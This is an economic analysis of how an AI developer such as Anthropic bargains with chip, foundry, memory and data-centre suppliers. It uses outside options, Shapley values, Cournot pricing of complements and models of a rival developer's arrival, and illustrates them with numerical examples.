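The best field evidence concerns wages. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) measured how the wages of people who already had jobs responded to four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. If workers and employers set wages by a Nash bargain, with unemployment as the worker's fallback, an extra dollar of benefits should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. The paper estimated an increase of less than 1 cent and could rule out more than 3 cents.

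The outside option principle easily explains this for most employees. Few would quit to live on benefits, so somewhat higher benefits do not make a threat to quit believable. But wages were just as insensitive to benefits among people hired out of unemployment. They can draw benefits while they hold out for better pay, so for them the benefits resemble an inside option and should have had some effect. Perhaps many employers set a wage for the job and do not bargain with each recruit. Jäger and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours theories in which the value of being out of work hardly affects pay.

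A contract for several gigawatts of computing capacity has no set wage, and lawyers for both sides negotiate every clause. The finding that benefits do not act as an inside option may therefore have little bearing on such contracts. The more useful lesson for an AI developer is that a fallback it would hate to use will probably not improve its terms. The study does not test what happens when a party has a good alternative, such as another supplier with chips ready to deliver.

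### The supplier's other customers

A supplier's main outside option is to sell the same capacity to someone else. Suppose again that a cluster costs 50 to provide and is worth 150 to the leading developer. If other developers would pay 80 for it, the supplier's outside option is worth 30. That is less than the 50 it earns from an even split with the leader, so the option doesn't affect the price and the leader pays 100. If a shortage pushes the other developers' bids up to 110, the option is worth 60 and the leader has to pay 110. Any further increase in those bids raises the leader's price by the same amount.

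This complicates the comparison between leader and laggard as a test of bargaining power. In the first case, the leader pays 100 and a laggard pays 80. In the second, both pay 110, although the supplier has the same skill and patience as before. A severe shortage can therefore hide a supplier's bargaining power over the leader. That power could reappear if the lead grew. For example, if the surplus in the deal with the leader doubled to 200 and the other bids stayed at 110, the supplier would again do better with an even split than with its outside option, and the leader would pay 150.

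The other customers' bids also depend on bargaining. If only one other developer wants the cluster and values it at 110, the supplier would have to bargain with that developer too, and might get 30 of the 60 at stake. It gets close to 60 only if several such buyers compete. Each of those buyers may also have alternatives of its own. *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options* (Talamàs, 2019) offers a way to solve for all these bargains together without circular reasoning. In its model, various shocks spread through outside options from the top of a market downwards, but not back up.

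Suppliers of AI hardware had plenty of other customers in 2026. AMD announced a deal with Anthropic in July, but Meta had already planned in February to buy up to 6 gigawatts of its GPUs, three times the maximum in Anthropic's deal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that Microsoft was also installing AMD's systems. AMD could probably sell the chips elsewhere if it fell out with Anthropic. A landlord with one enormous site might find it harder to replace Anthropic. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, and few other tenants could take on payments that large at 90 days' notice.

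When only the developer knows what the deal is worth, a good outside option can even leave a supplier worse off than having nowhere else to sell. In the earlier example of private information, a developer with little at stake proved it by waiting a year. If the supplier can sell on the spot market in the meantime, that developer may lose the cluster by waiting, so it is less free to prove its claim by delaying. Wickelgren shows in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* that buyers with a lot at stake then cannot always accept the first offer. If they did, a quick refusal would prove that a buyer had little at stake, so they would refuse too, to get the lower price.

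### Anthropic's four kinds of chips

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in finding alternatives. Data-centre deals state capacity in gigawatts, the electric power the computers draw. By mid-2026 Anthropic had agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It had also planned to buy up to 1 gigawatt of additional Nvidia capacity. Its deal with AMD covers up to 2 gigawatts, with the first systems due in the first half of 2027.

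Press coverage often presents these purchases as a way to gain leverage. 赵 argues in *Anthropic被曝测试AMD GPU，AI巨头正在系统性降低单一算力依赖* that relying on one chip supplier weakens a developer's bargaining position and ties it to one technology. The plan to use AMD chips first came out by accident, when the research firm SemiAnalysis noticed signs of it in code an AMD executive had posted publicly. A developer that wants better terms from Nvidia has some reason to welcome such a leak, because an alternative can't affect Nvidia's offers if Nvidia doesn't know about it. In October, *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) described Anthropic's pool of different chips as an important signal to the chip industry.

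The leverage the pool provides depends on the cost of moving work from one kind of chip to another. Suppose another chip would leave the developer with 70, but rewriting its software for that chip would cost 30. The outside option is then worth 40, which is less than the 50 the developer would get from an even split of 100, so it doesn't change the bargain. Now suppose the developer has already made most of its software portable, so that a move costs only 5. The option is then worth 65, and the developer's share rises to 65. The developer gains 15 from portability even if it keeps buying the same chips. Anthropic has already paid most of the cost of its software for spreading work among chips, which makes a threat to move easier to believe.

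Suppliers that want to take business from Nvidia also benefit from lowering this cost. AMD's deal includes a multi-year effort to use Claude to improve its software, mainly ROCm, the platform that converts a customer's models into a form that AMD chips can run. AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Time reduces the value of an alternative as well. A second source that would be worth 70 once it is running, but needs two years to get there, is worth only about 41 today to a developer with a 30% discount rate. That can still help, since such a developer would otherwise get about 25 from a supplier with a 10% rate. But the figure of 70 assumes that the lead will be as profitable in two years as it is today. (A developer could also simply wait for its supplier's position to weaken, though a rival developer may arrive in the meantime.)

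More importantly, Anthropic may have no unused supply to switch to. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. A developer that already needs every chip it can get from Google cannot threaten to replace Amazon's chips with Google's, because it would be using Google's chips anyway.

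A developer can do better with several suppliers than with one, even if it buys from all of them and has none in reserve, provided that each additional cluster is worth less than the one before. Suppose a first cluster would create a surplus of 100 and a second would add 60. If one supplier owns both, it splits the 160 evenly with the developer, which keeps 80. If two suppliers own one each, and each expects the other to reach a deal, each can withhold only the 60 that its own cluster adds. Each supplier then gets 30, and the developer keeps 100. The developer gains nothing from having two suppliers if the second cluster is worth as much as the first, and it can lose if the inputs are complements.

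Other deals seem to be mainly insurance or extra capacity. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion to Volta, a start-up then seven months old, and *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) compared Anthropic's buying to a hedging strategy. Volta will provide 133 megawatts in Norway over six years, according to Forkast. This capacity uses Nvidia's chips, as SpaceX's does, so these deals give Anthropic more companies to rent from but don't make it less dependent on Nvidia. *Anthropic自研芯片落子* (鲍) reports that Anthropic has also placed a first order of about $250 million with Fractile, a British chip start-up. The order is far too small to replace any of the main suppliers, but it might help Anthropic find out whether Fractile could become one.

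Alternative suppliers are most useful to a developer before it signs a contract. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic now owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. Moving work elsewhere would not reduce those minimum payments. Anthropic can still use its choice of chips to negotiate better terms for capacity beyond the minimum and for its next contracts.

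### The same factories behind the alternatives

Anthropic buys from four chip designers, so it has alternatives to each of them, but it has hardly any alternative to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the four designers' accelerators. A custom chip that Anthropic plans to design could become an exception, because Samsung would reportedly manufacture it (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*).

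Anthropic also cannot avoid the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by changing chips. Moving to AMD could increase its dependence on them, because AMD's Helios system holds 31 terabytes of HBM4 for 72 GPUs, 50% more than Nvidia's leading system.

Competition among chip designers can also leave the developer more exposed to a price increase from a supplier the designers share. Suppose Anthropic and Nvidia bargain over a surplus of 100, and Anthropic could get 65 by moving to TPUs. Because 65 is more than half the surplus, Anthropic gets 65 and Nvidia gets 35. If TSMC then raises its price by 10 for both kinds of chips, the surplus falls to 90 and the value of moving to TPUs falls to 55. That is still more than half the surplus, so Anthropic gets 55 and bears the whole increase, while Nvidia keeps its 35. If Anthropic had no alternative to Nvidia, the two firms would split the surplus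 evenly before and after the increase, and each would lose 5.

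## When several suppliers are each indispensable

A developer may have to satisfy several essential suppliers at once. Suppose there are four: a chip designer, a foundry, a memory maker and the owner of a data centre. The deal is still worth 100, but only if all four take part. They cannot each get the 50 that a single supplier as patient as the developer would get, and theories that extend the two-party bargain to more parties predict different outcomes.

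### Sharing by average contribution

Lloyd Shapley proposed one answer in 1953. Imagine that the parties enter a room one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value that the group in the room can create. A party's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, wrote it as

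φi = E[v(Pi ∪ {i}) − v(Pi)]

Here v(S) is what a group S can earn without the others, Pi is the group that arrived before party i, and E is the average over all orders of arrival.

With a developer and four essential suppliers, the first four parties to arrive add nothing and the fifth adds 100. Each party comes last in a fifth of the possible orders of arrival, so each gets 20. With n essential suppliers, each party gets 100/(n + 1), which is 50 with one supplier, 33 with two and 25 with three.

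Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which are set out in *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007). The parties share the whole value. Two parties that add the same amount to every group get equal shares. A party that never adds anything gets nothing. If the parties treat two deals as one, each gets the sum of what it would have received from the two separately.

Size does not directly affect the result. In one of Serrano's examples, two parties in a parliament have 46 seats each, a third has 5 and three others have 1 each, and a law needs 51 votes. The party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, as much as either large party, because any two of those three can form a majority. The one-seat parties get nothing. Likewise, a memory maker whose product makes up a tenth of a server's cost gets as much as the foundry if both are essential.

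The result therefore depends on who counts as a separate party. ASML is also essential, as is any firm that is the only maker of a part for ASML's machines. With nine essential suppliers, the developer gets 10. A foundry could raise its share by splitting into two firms that each own an indispensable step. So the figure of 20 illustrates how each additional veto reduces the developer's share, but it is a poor estimate of what any real developer keeps.

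Ferrari and Pesaresi (2026), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, give a reason to expect many hard-to-replace suppliers. In their model, suppliers choose how specialised to make their products. Specialisation makes a product more valuable to the customers who can use it, but harder to replace. If one input goes missing, production stops and the suppliers of all the other inputs lose their sales too. Suppliers don't take the others' losses into account, so they specialise more than would be best overall. The weakest link is the input whose supply is most likely to fail without a replacement being found, which is not necessarily the one that fails most often.

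Economists usually treat the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, but self-interested bargaining can also produce it. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen party proposes a division and the others respond in turn. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing and take its input with it. When the parties' strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds, the average payoffs are the Shapley values. That restriction matters, because in Shaked's three-player game, which lacks it, patient players could end up with any division.

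### Three memory makers instead of one

If the three makers of high-bandwidth memory sell interchangeable products and each has enough spare capacity for the whole project, the deal has seven parties but needs only five of them. A maker then adds value only if it arrives after the developer and the other three suppliers but before both of its competitors. That happens in 48 of the 5,040 possible orders of arrival, so each maker gets about 0.95. The developer and the other three suppliers each get about 24.3.

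Competition thus reduces the memory industry's gain by about 17 from the 20 that a monopolist would get. The developer gains only 4.3 of that, and the other essential suppliers get the rest. A developer may therefore bear the whole cost of bringing in a second memory maker but keep only a quarter of the benefit.

The core, another solution that Serrano discusses, gives the memory makers less. It contains only the divisions that no group of parties could improve on by making its own deal. If one maker got even 1, the developer and the other suppliers could replace it with a competitor willing to take less, so all three makers get nothing. The core does not determine how the other four parties divide the 100, because each of them is indispensable.

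Now suppose memory is short and the project needs everything the three makers can produce. Each maker alone can stop the project, so there are six essential suppliers, and each of the seven parties gets about 14.3. The makers sell the same product as before, but scarcity has turned them from substitutes into complements, and their combined share rises from 2.9 to 42.9.

A real shortage would probably be milder, because two thirds of the memory would usually support a smaller cluster of some value. If each maker's memory adds a third of the 100, the project amounts to three deals, each worth 33.3 and each with five essential parties. Each maker gets 6.7 from its one deal, and the developer gets 20 from all three. The table also includes a case in which any two of the three makers can supply the project.

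| Memory the project needs | Each maker | Three makers together | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one maker's | 0.95 | 2.9 | 24.3 |
| Any two makers' | 4.8 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| All three makers', each adding a third of the value | 6.7 | 20 | 20 |
| All three makers', with no value unless all supply | 14.3 | 42.9 | 14.3 |

A developer that rents capacity to serve customers is nearer the third row, since half as many chips can serve perhaps half as many users. One that wants to train a single very large model before anyone else may be nearer the last. (None of these figures is a forecast of memory prices, which also depend on what all the other buyers bid.)

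Shapley noticed that sellers of an oversupplied good might deliberately create a shortage. In his example, some traders own a left glove and others a right glove, and only a pair has value. If there is one more right glove than left, competition drives the price of right gloves to zero. But the owners of right gloves could choose two of them to stay out of the market, which would make right gloves scarce. Memory makers have a similar incentive to keep little spare capacity, although any one of them would gain by expanding while the others held back.

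### Separate prices for parts of one product

So far the suppliers have divided a fixed 100. But if they charge by the chip or the megawatt, a high total price also makes the developer buy less. Cournot (1838, reprinted 2008) analysed this problem in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc, where the metals' only use was to be combined into brass. Each monopolist sets its own price and takes the other's as given.

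The same reasoning applies to a unit of computing capacity. Let P be the total price of all its inputs, let buyers want 100 − P units, and let production cost nothing. A seller that charges p earns p(100 − P). If it raises its price by a small amount, it gains that amount on each of the 100 − P units still sold, but loses p on every unit that buyers give up. The two effects balance when

p = 100 − P

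With n sellers, P is n times p, so p = 100/(n + 1). Four sellers charge 20 each and 80 together. They sell 20 units and earn 1,600 in total. A single seller of all four inputs would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. Buyers would also be better off, because the value they get beyond what they pay would be 1,250 instead of 200.

The separate sellers do worse because each one, when it raises its price, considers only its own lost sales, although the other three lose just as many. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, gives the example of a peanut butter monopolist and a jelly monopolist whose customers want equal amounts of each. Each charges $4 a jar and earns $4 million. If both cut the price to $3.60, each would earn $4.16 million. But if only one cut its price, to $3.20 so that the two jars together still cost $7.20, its profit would fall to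 $3.12 million.

Contracts for computing capacity can avoid much of this loss because they usually fix a quantity as well as a price. The parties can agree on the number of gigawatts that creates the most value and then negotiate the price. The problem is worse where firms post a price and let customers decide how much to buy, as in short-term chip rental.

When the surplus is fixed, suppliers of complements should want to sell separately, although Cournot's result suggests that they should want to sell jointly. Four separate suppliers together get 80 of the 100 by the Shapley value, whereas one firm that owned all four inputs would get 50. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) similarly finds that two groups of workers form separate unions if the employer needs both, and a joint union if it can replace one with the other. Interchangeable memory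 makers are like the replaceable workers, and would raise their combined share from 2.9 to 20 by selling as one firm. *Multi-union Bargaining* finds that complementary unions stay separate even though the employer then hires fewer workers from both. So the suppliers of an AI developer may not want to remove the inefficiency that Cournot described.

Cournot also found that a capacity limit can leave the split between the sellers undetermined. If the four can supply only 10 units between them, buyers will pay 90 per unit. No seller wants to cut its price, since there is nothing more to sell, and none wants to raise it as long as it gets at least 10. Any one seller might therefore get anywhere from 10 to 60 of the 90. Cournot dismissed this as a curiosity of the abstract model because he believed that real prices are always determinate. It looks less like a curiosity in a market as short of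 capacity as that of 2026, where something outside the model, such as patience or the timing of contracts, has to determine the split.

Relieving a bottleneck also shifts money between suppliers. Cournot considered two inputs, each made by competing producers, and supposed that production of one had reached its limit. Raising the limit lowers the price of that input and raises the price of the other, though the total price still falls. If TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck in early 2026, as its customers told C.C. Wei, new foundry capacity should increase the price memory makers can charge.

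### Negotiating all at once

A developer may negotiate with its four suppliers separately but at the same time. Economists often assume that each pair splits the gain from its own agreement by Nash's rule, taking for granted that all the other pairs will agree. *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) traces this approach to a 1988 paper by Horn and Wolinsky. The approach is popular in competition policy, and the US Federal Communications Commission used a similar model to examine the merger of Comcast and NBC.

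With essential suppliers, the outcome depends on when the developer has to pay. If it pays only once production goes ahead, each supplier knows that the other three will take their payments out of the same 100. A supplier gets half of what is left:

p = (100 − 3p)/2

This gives p = 20, the same as the Shapley value, and in general 100/(n + 1).

Suppose the developer must pay the foundry, the chip designer and the landlord whether or not it reaches an agreement with the memory maker. Those payments then don't affect the value of the agreement, which is worth the full 100 to the two of them, and the memory maker gets half, or 50. The same reasoning applies to the other three suppliers. Together, the four would demand 200 for a project worth 100, so the developer would not start. Collard-Wexler and colleagues make this point with a car manufacturer that buys from three parts suppliers and would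 lose half the value of the car at such prices. With only two suppliers, the project is just feasible, but the manufacturer keeps practically nothing.

Many suppliers cost a developer more when it is impatient. A developer with a discount rate of 30% keeps 25% of the total when it faces one supplier with a rate of 10%. If it faces four such suppliers and pays only when production goes ahead, each takes 75% of what the others leave, or about 23% of the total, and the developer keeps less than 8%.

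The minimum payments that Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers are probably less risky than they sound, because a cloud company rents out working computers and so has to bring the chips, memory and power together itself. Anthropic presumably does not pay for processors that arrive without memory. It takes on more of the risk of a missing component when it leases a data centre and obtains the chips separately, because it could owe rent on the building before it has chips to put in it.

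The pairwise model is more convincing for substitutes than for complements. Earlier versions assumed that a firm sends a different agent to each meeting and that these agents cannot communicate. Collard-Wexler and colleagues drop that assumption and still get the same prices, but only if the suppliers are substitutes or their complementarity is limited. Three or more perfect complements with unconditional payments do not meet this condition. Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019), in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, object that the model makes firms act as if they were bargaining against themselves, and suggest an alternative based on the Shapley value.

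### Negotiating in sequence

If the developer signs with suppliers one at a time, each will care about its place in the queue. The table shows illustrative results from applying Nash's rule at each step, with equal patience and four essential suppliers.

| When the developer pays | First to sign | Second | Third | Last to sign | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On signing each contract | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 6.25 |
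| Only if production goes ahead | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

If the developer pays on signing, the last supplier does best. By then the developer can't recover its earlier payments, so it and the last supplier share the full 100. The third supplier can share only the 50 that the developer expects to keep after the last negotiation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier supplier. Every supplier would therefore like to be last, just as a homeowner on a planned railway route would like to sell after all the neighbours have.

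If payment depends on production, the advantage shifts from the last supplier to sign to the first. The first supplier can get a promise of 50, because most of what the developer concedes comes out of the shares of suppliers who have yet to sign. Cash contracts therefore create the incentive to settle last, and a developer can remove it by paying on completion. To keep more than 6.25, the developer also has to stop suppliers from gaining by going first. It could, for example, negotiate all the contracts together and make each conditional on the others, which would give it 20.

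Talks may stall when every supplier wants to be the last to sign. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) studied one player who bargains with several others in turn and signs binding cash contracts. If the players are patient, they can take a long time to agree, even though none has private information. The possible delay grows quickly with the number of parties, and a large group may never agree. In *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (2009), the central player can go back and forth between the others and play them off against each other. Delay is still possible, and the maximum delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

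These results show how badly a negotiation can go, but the same models can also have equilibria in which the parties agree sooner. Four or five essential suppliers are also far fewer than the large groups in which Cai found that talks can fail forever. However, delay would hurt a developer with a short lead more than it hurts the patient players in the model.

### The dispute over patent royalties

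Patents are the best-studied case in which many owners can each block one product. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, argued that a patent on one small component can be worth far more in a negotiation than the component itself, because its owner can threaten to have a court stop sales of the entire product. When hundreds or thousands of patents cover a single technical standard, the royalties add up, which is called royalty stacking. They also thought that courts tend to set royalties too high in such cases. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded the research, and companies that sell complex products stand to gain from lower royalties.

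Elhauge (2008) soon replied, in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, that the royalties these models predict are often, perhaps usually, below the best rate. A share that looks excessive to a manufacturer may be no more than the reward an inventor needs. The same question arises with chips, since a foundry's profits help pay for its next factory.

Hartline and Barblan (2016), in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, looked at third- and fourth-generation mobile phones, where stacking should be especially visible if the theory is right. They found none of the harm to competition that it predicts and saw no reason for courts or regulators to step in. This is good evidence against the extreme outcome, in which the suppliers' demands add up to more than the product is worth and nobody makes it. It is weaker evidence against Cournot's version,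 because a market can grow fast and still be smaller than it would have been with lower royalties.

Phone makers may also have avoided the worst effects through arrangements that the simple models leave out. Two firms that need each other's patents can exchange licences, and patent owners can form a pool that licenses all their patents at one price, much as Cournot's copper and zinc monopolists would set one price if they merged. An AI developer has less to exchange with a foundry than one phone maker has with another. But it knows who its essential suppliers are before it starts, whereas a manufacturer may not discover a patent until its owner sues.

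### Suppliers in a chain

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia form a supply chain rather than all bargaining with the developer together. The Shapley value is the same either way, because the deal is worth nothing unless the whole chain is complete. The chain structure does matter a good deal if the firms set prices one after another.

With Cournot's demand of 100 − P again but no cloud company, ASML sets a price, TSMC adds a markup and Nvidia adds another. ASML moves first, knowing that the firms below will absorb part of any increase by cutting their markups. It charges 50, TSMC raises the price to 75 and Nvidia raises it to 87.5. They sell 12.5 units and earn 625, 312.5 and 156.25. If each had sold its input directly to the final buyers, the total price would have been 75 and each would have earned 625. A chain of posted prices therefore hurts everyone below ASML, including the buyer. Economists call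 this double marginalisation, and it is a standard argument for merging successive stages.

However, firms this large negotiate, and what each one gets depends on when they pay each other. Suppose ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the developer divide a fixed 100, bargaining in order from the top of the chain down. If every payment depends on the final sale, ASML gets 50, TSMC 25, and Nvidia and the developer 12.5 each. If each firm has to pay its supplier before it bargains with its customer, the developer gets 50, Nvidia 25, and TSMC and ASML 12.5 each. The developer gets more in the second case because it bargains only with Nvidia, which has already paid TSMC and cannot use that cost to argue for a higher price.

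It is more realistic to assume that suppliers at the top of the chain are paid in advance, because TSMC buys lithography machines long before anyone knows which developer will use the resulting chips. For the same reason, ASML can hardly charge more for the part of a machine's output that ends up with the leader. If the leader's surplus unexpectedly doubles after TSMC and ASML have signed their contracts, Nvidia and the developer split the extra 100. TSMC and ASML can't raise their prices until their next contracts, and then only as far as their own customers' demand has grown.

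## How the expected arrival of a rival developer changes the split

A developer's lead may end before its supply contracts do, or even before it signs them. If the leader and a supplier both expect a rival developer to match the leader's capability soon, their bargain changes in three ways. The leader's extra profits may end sooner, so a slow negotiation costs it more. The supplier gains another customer that can make equally good use of its input. And once the two developers sell close substitutes, they will undercut each other's prices, which leaves less value for developers and suppliers to divide.

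No published model seems to combine an essential supplier, a leading developer and a rival's arrival date. Recent models of the AI supply chain mostly cover the developer's customers rather than its suppliers. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), the developer is itself the powerful supplier, selling access to its model to firms that compete with its own applications. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) also studies a model provider and the firms that build on it, and examines which policies benefit consumers. General bargaining theory can still answer much of the question.

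### A known arrival date

Suppose the supplier and the leader both know when a rival developer will match the leader. The supplier has one cluster to sell, and the deal is worth 100 whenever they make it. An even split today would give the supplier 50. Once the rival arrives, two developers would compete for the cluster, and the supplier could get 90. At a continuously compounded discount rate of 10%, 90 in T years is worth 90e^(−0.1T) today, which is more than 50 if T is less than about 5.9 years. If the rival is a year away, waiting is worth about 81 to the supplier, so the leader has to offer at least that much.

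The supplier can do better still by agreeing to a deal before the rival arrives. Waiting a year would reduce the present value of the whole deal from 100 to 90.5, so agreeing today saves 9.5. If the firms share this saving equally, the supplier gets about 86. When the rival is T years away, the supplier gets 50 + 40e^(−0.1T). That is 72 when the rival is 5.9 years away, although refusing to deal until then would be worth no more than an even split.

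These results assume that the rival's arrival doesn't reduce the value of the deal. If a price war between the two developers left only 40 to divide, the supplier would get at most 40 by waiting, less than the 50 it could get now, so it could not believably threaten to wait. But the leader would still have reason to fear the arrival, because it would be left with nothing. The arrival date can therefore affect the split even if neither firm would choose to wait for it.

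### An uncertain arrival date

Usually neither firm knows when the rival will arrive. The simplest assumption is that it arrives at a constant rate of λ per year, which makes the expected wait 1/λ years. Binmore and colleagues' model of breakdown then applies. Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, gives the example of bargainers who get fed up and walk away at an unpredictable moment. The mathematics is the same if a rival developer's new AI model interrupts the talks.

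When the rival arrives, the supplier gets a breakdown payoff of bS and the leader gets bD. These payoffs include whatever the two firms could still earn by making a new deal with each other. Let s be the supplier's share of the 100 and r the discount rate of both firms. When offers follow each other quickly, the firms settle where a short delay would cost them equally. For the supplier, the cost of delay per year is (r + λ)s − λbS, because it loses interest on s and also risks getting bS in place of s. The leader's cost has the same form, so

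(r + λ)s − λbS = (r + λ)(100 − s) − λbD

s = 50 + λ(bS − bD) / (2(r + λ))

Suppose that after the rival arrives, the supplier would get 50 and the leader nothing, because the two developers would bid away all their profit from the cluster. At a discount rate of 10%, the supplier gets 62.5 today if the firms expect the rival in ten years, 72.7 if they expect it in one year and 74.4 if they expect it in three months. Its share can't exceed 75, however close the rival is. It makes little difference whether the firms expect the rival in three months or a year, but an error in bS, the amount the supplier would get after the arrival, can matter much more. If bS is 30 instead of 50, the supplier's share with the rival expected in one year falls from 72.7 to 63.6.

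Only the difference between the two firms' breakdown payoffs affects the split. If the rival's arrival would leave both firms with 25, or both with nothing, the split stays even no matter how soon the rival arrives. A Chinese rival might leave the split between an American leader and its chip supplier roughly even. The rival could take the leader's customers, but US export controls limit which chips it can buy, so the supplier and the leader would still need each other, though they would have less to divide.

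The rival's expected arrival gives the leader a reason to hurry, and it gives the supplier one too if it would lower what the supplier can earn. Adding λ to the leader's discount rate alone accounts only for the leader's reason. For an arrival expected in a year, the leader's rate would be 110% and the supplier's 10%, and the supplier would get 92. This result assumes that the supplier could also get 92 from the new competition.

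A shared risk can help an impatient leading developer. With discount rates of 30% for the leader and 10% for the supplier, and no risk of arrival, the supplier gets 75. If an arrival expected in a year would leave both with nothing, the supplier gets only 54, because the large risk they share matters more than the difference in their patience. If the arrival would instead leave the supplier with 50 and the leader with nothing, the supplier gets 75 whatever the expected date.

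The leader is more exposed to a rival's arrival when it has several essential suppliers. If it has four, all five parties are equally patient and no rival is expected, the leader keeps 20. If a rival is instead expected in a year, and its arrival would leave each supplier with 12.5 and the leader with nothing, the leader keeps about 11 when all five parties take equal shares of the gain from agreeing.

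### A larger share of a smaller amount

So far an agreement has been worth 100 no matter when the rival arrives, but a longer lead earns more. Suppose the deal produces a surplus of 10 a year while the lead lasts, so that a permanent lead is worth 100 at a discount rate of 10%. When a rival arrives, competition leaves a surplus with a present value of 40, and the supplier gets all of it, even if it has already signed with the leader. The two firms therefore bargain only over the surplus earned before the rival arrives, which they split evenly.

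| Expected arrival | Total value | Supplier gets | Leader gets | Supplier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| In ten years | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| In one year | 45.5 | 40.9 | 4.5 | 90% |
| In three months | 41.5 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 97% |

An earlier arrival raises the supplier's share but lowers the amount it receives. In this example, the supplier would prefer the leader to stay ahead forever. It would welcome a rival only if the competitive market were worth more to it than the 50 it gets from a permanent leader. That may be true of a chip designer that can sell everything it makes to many equally capable developers, but the leader would still lose from the rival's arrival.

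### When a new supplier may arrive too

The same formula shows how the possible arrival of a second source lowers the existing supplier's share. Suppose a second source would leave the leader with 50 and the existing supplier with nothing. The supplier's share today then falls to 37.5 if the second source is expected in ten years, 27.3 if in one year, and 25.6 if in three months. If a rival developer is expected as well, the split also depends on which is likely to arrive first. With the rival expected in one year and the second source in three, the supplier gets about 62. In the AI industry the order of arrival will often favour the supplier, because a rival developer needs only one good model, while a new foundry takes years to build.

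*Bargaining with Arrival of New Traders* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2010) analyses a market in which new buyers and sellers may arrive and only the buyer knows what the good is worth to it. The seller makes all the offers but can't commit to a future price. Without arrivals, a seller that can revise its price quickly gets little more than the lowest value the buyer could place on the good, because the buyer waits for the next price cut. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

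The possibility of a second buyer rescues the seller, though only up to a point. On average the seller gets exactly what it could expect from making no offers and waiting for someone to arrive. If a newcomer is identical to the trader already there, and all the value then goes to the side with only one trader, a buyer that values the good at v pays

price = v · λb / (λb + λs + r)

where λb is the arrival rate of buyers, λs that of competing sellers, and r the discount rate. A leader with 100 at stake pays 91 if it expects a rival developer in a year and no second source. It pays 70 if a second source is also due in about three years, and 48 if one is due as soon as the rival. The seller's fear of competition enters the formula just as its discount rate does. A second source expected in three years costs the supplier as much leverage as adding 33 points to its discount rate. When new traders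 arrive often, Fuchs and Skrzypacz conclude, their relative arrival rates matter far more for the price than ordinary discounting.

The model also predicts delay, because the supplier starts with a high price and reduces it gradually. Developers with more at stake accept earlier. The supplier can't cut the price quickly, because developers would then wait for the cuts, and it would earn more by waiting for an auction between two developers. Suppose that the leader's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, that only rival developers can arrive, and that the discount rate is 10%. The average time to a deal is then 0.9 years if the firms expect a rival in a century, 3.3 years if they expect one in ten years, 0.9 years if they expect one in a year, and just under three months if they expect one in three months. The delay is longest in the ten-year case because a rival's arrival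 is likely enough to keep the price up but too slow to end the bargaining soon. When a rival is expected in a year, the supplier and the leader agree before it arrives only about 10% of the time.

The model fits a house better than a computing cluster, because a rival developer reduces what the leader can earn with the cluster, while a second buyer doesn't make a house less valuable to the first. The model can allow for this, since its general form sets the price at λ/(λ + r) times what the supplier would earn once the arrival happens. If competition cuts the value of the cluster from 100 to 40, a leader that expects a rival in a year pays 36 instead of 91. If instead the newcomer's value is independent of the leader's and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a leader whose value is 100 pays 45.

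### When the two firms expect different dates

A developer may be confident in its lead while its supplier, which also sells to other developers, expects them to catch up soon. Suppose the supplier would again get 50 after a rival arrives, and the leader would get nothing. If the leader expects a rival in ten years and the supplier expects one in three months, the leader will think 62.5 a reasonable share for the supplier, and the supplier will think 74.4 reasonable. Whether this disagreement delays the deal depends on when the firms expect to learn who is right.

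Suppose another developer has announced a new model for release in six months. If it matches the leader's model, the supplier can get 90 of the 100, and otherwise 50. The supplier thinks a match is 90% likely, so it expects to get 86. The leader thinks a match is only 10% likely, so it expects to keep 46. Discounted by six months at 10% a year, these amounts are worth about 82 and 44, or 126 together. No division of 100 gives both sides as much as they expect from waiting, so they wait for the release. They would wait for any release less than 2.8 years away.

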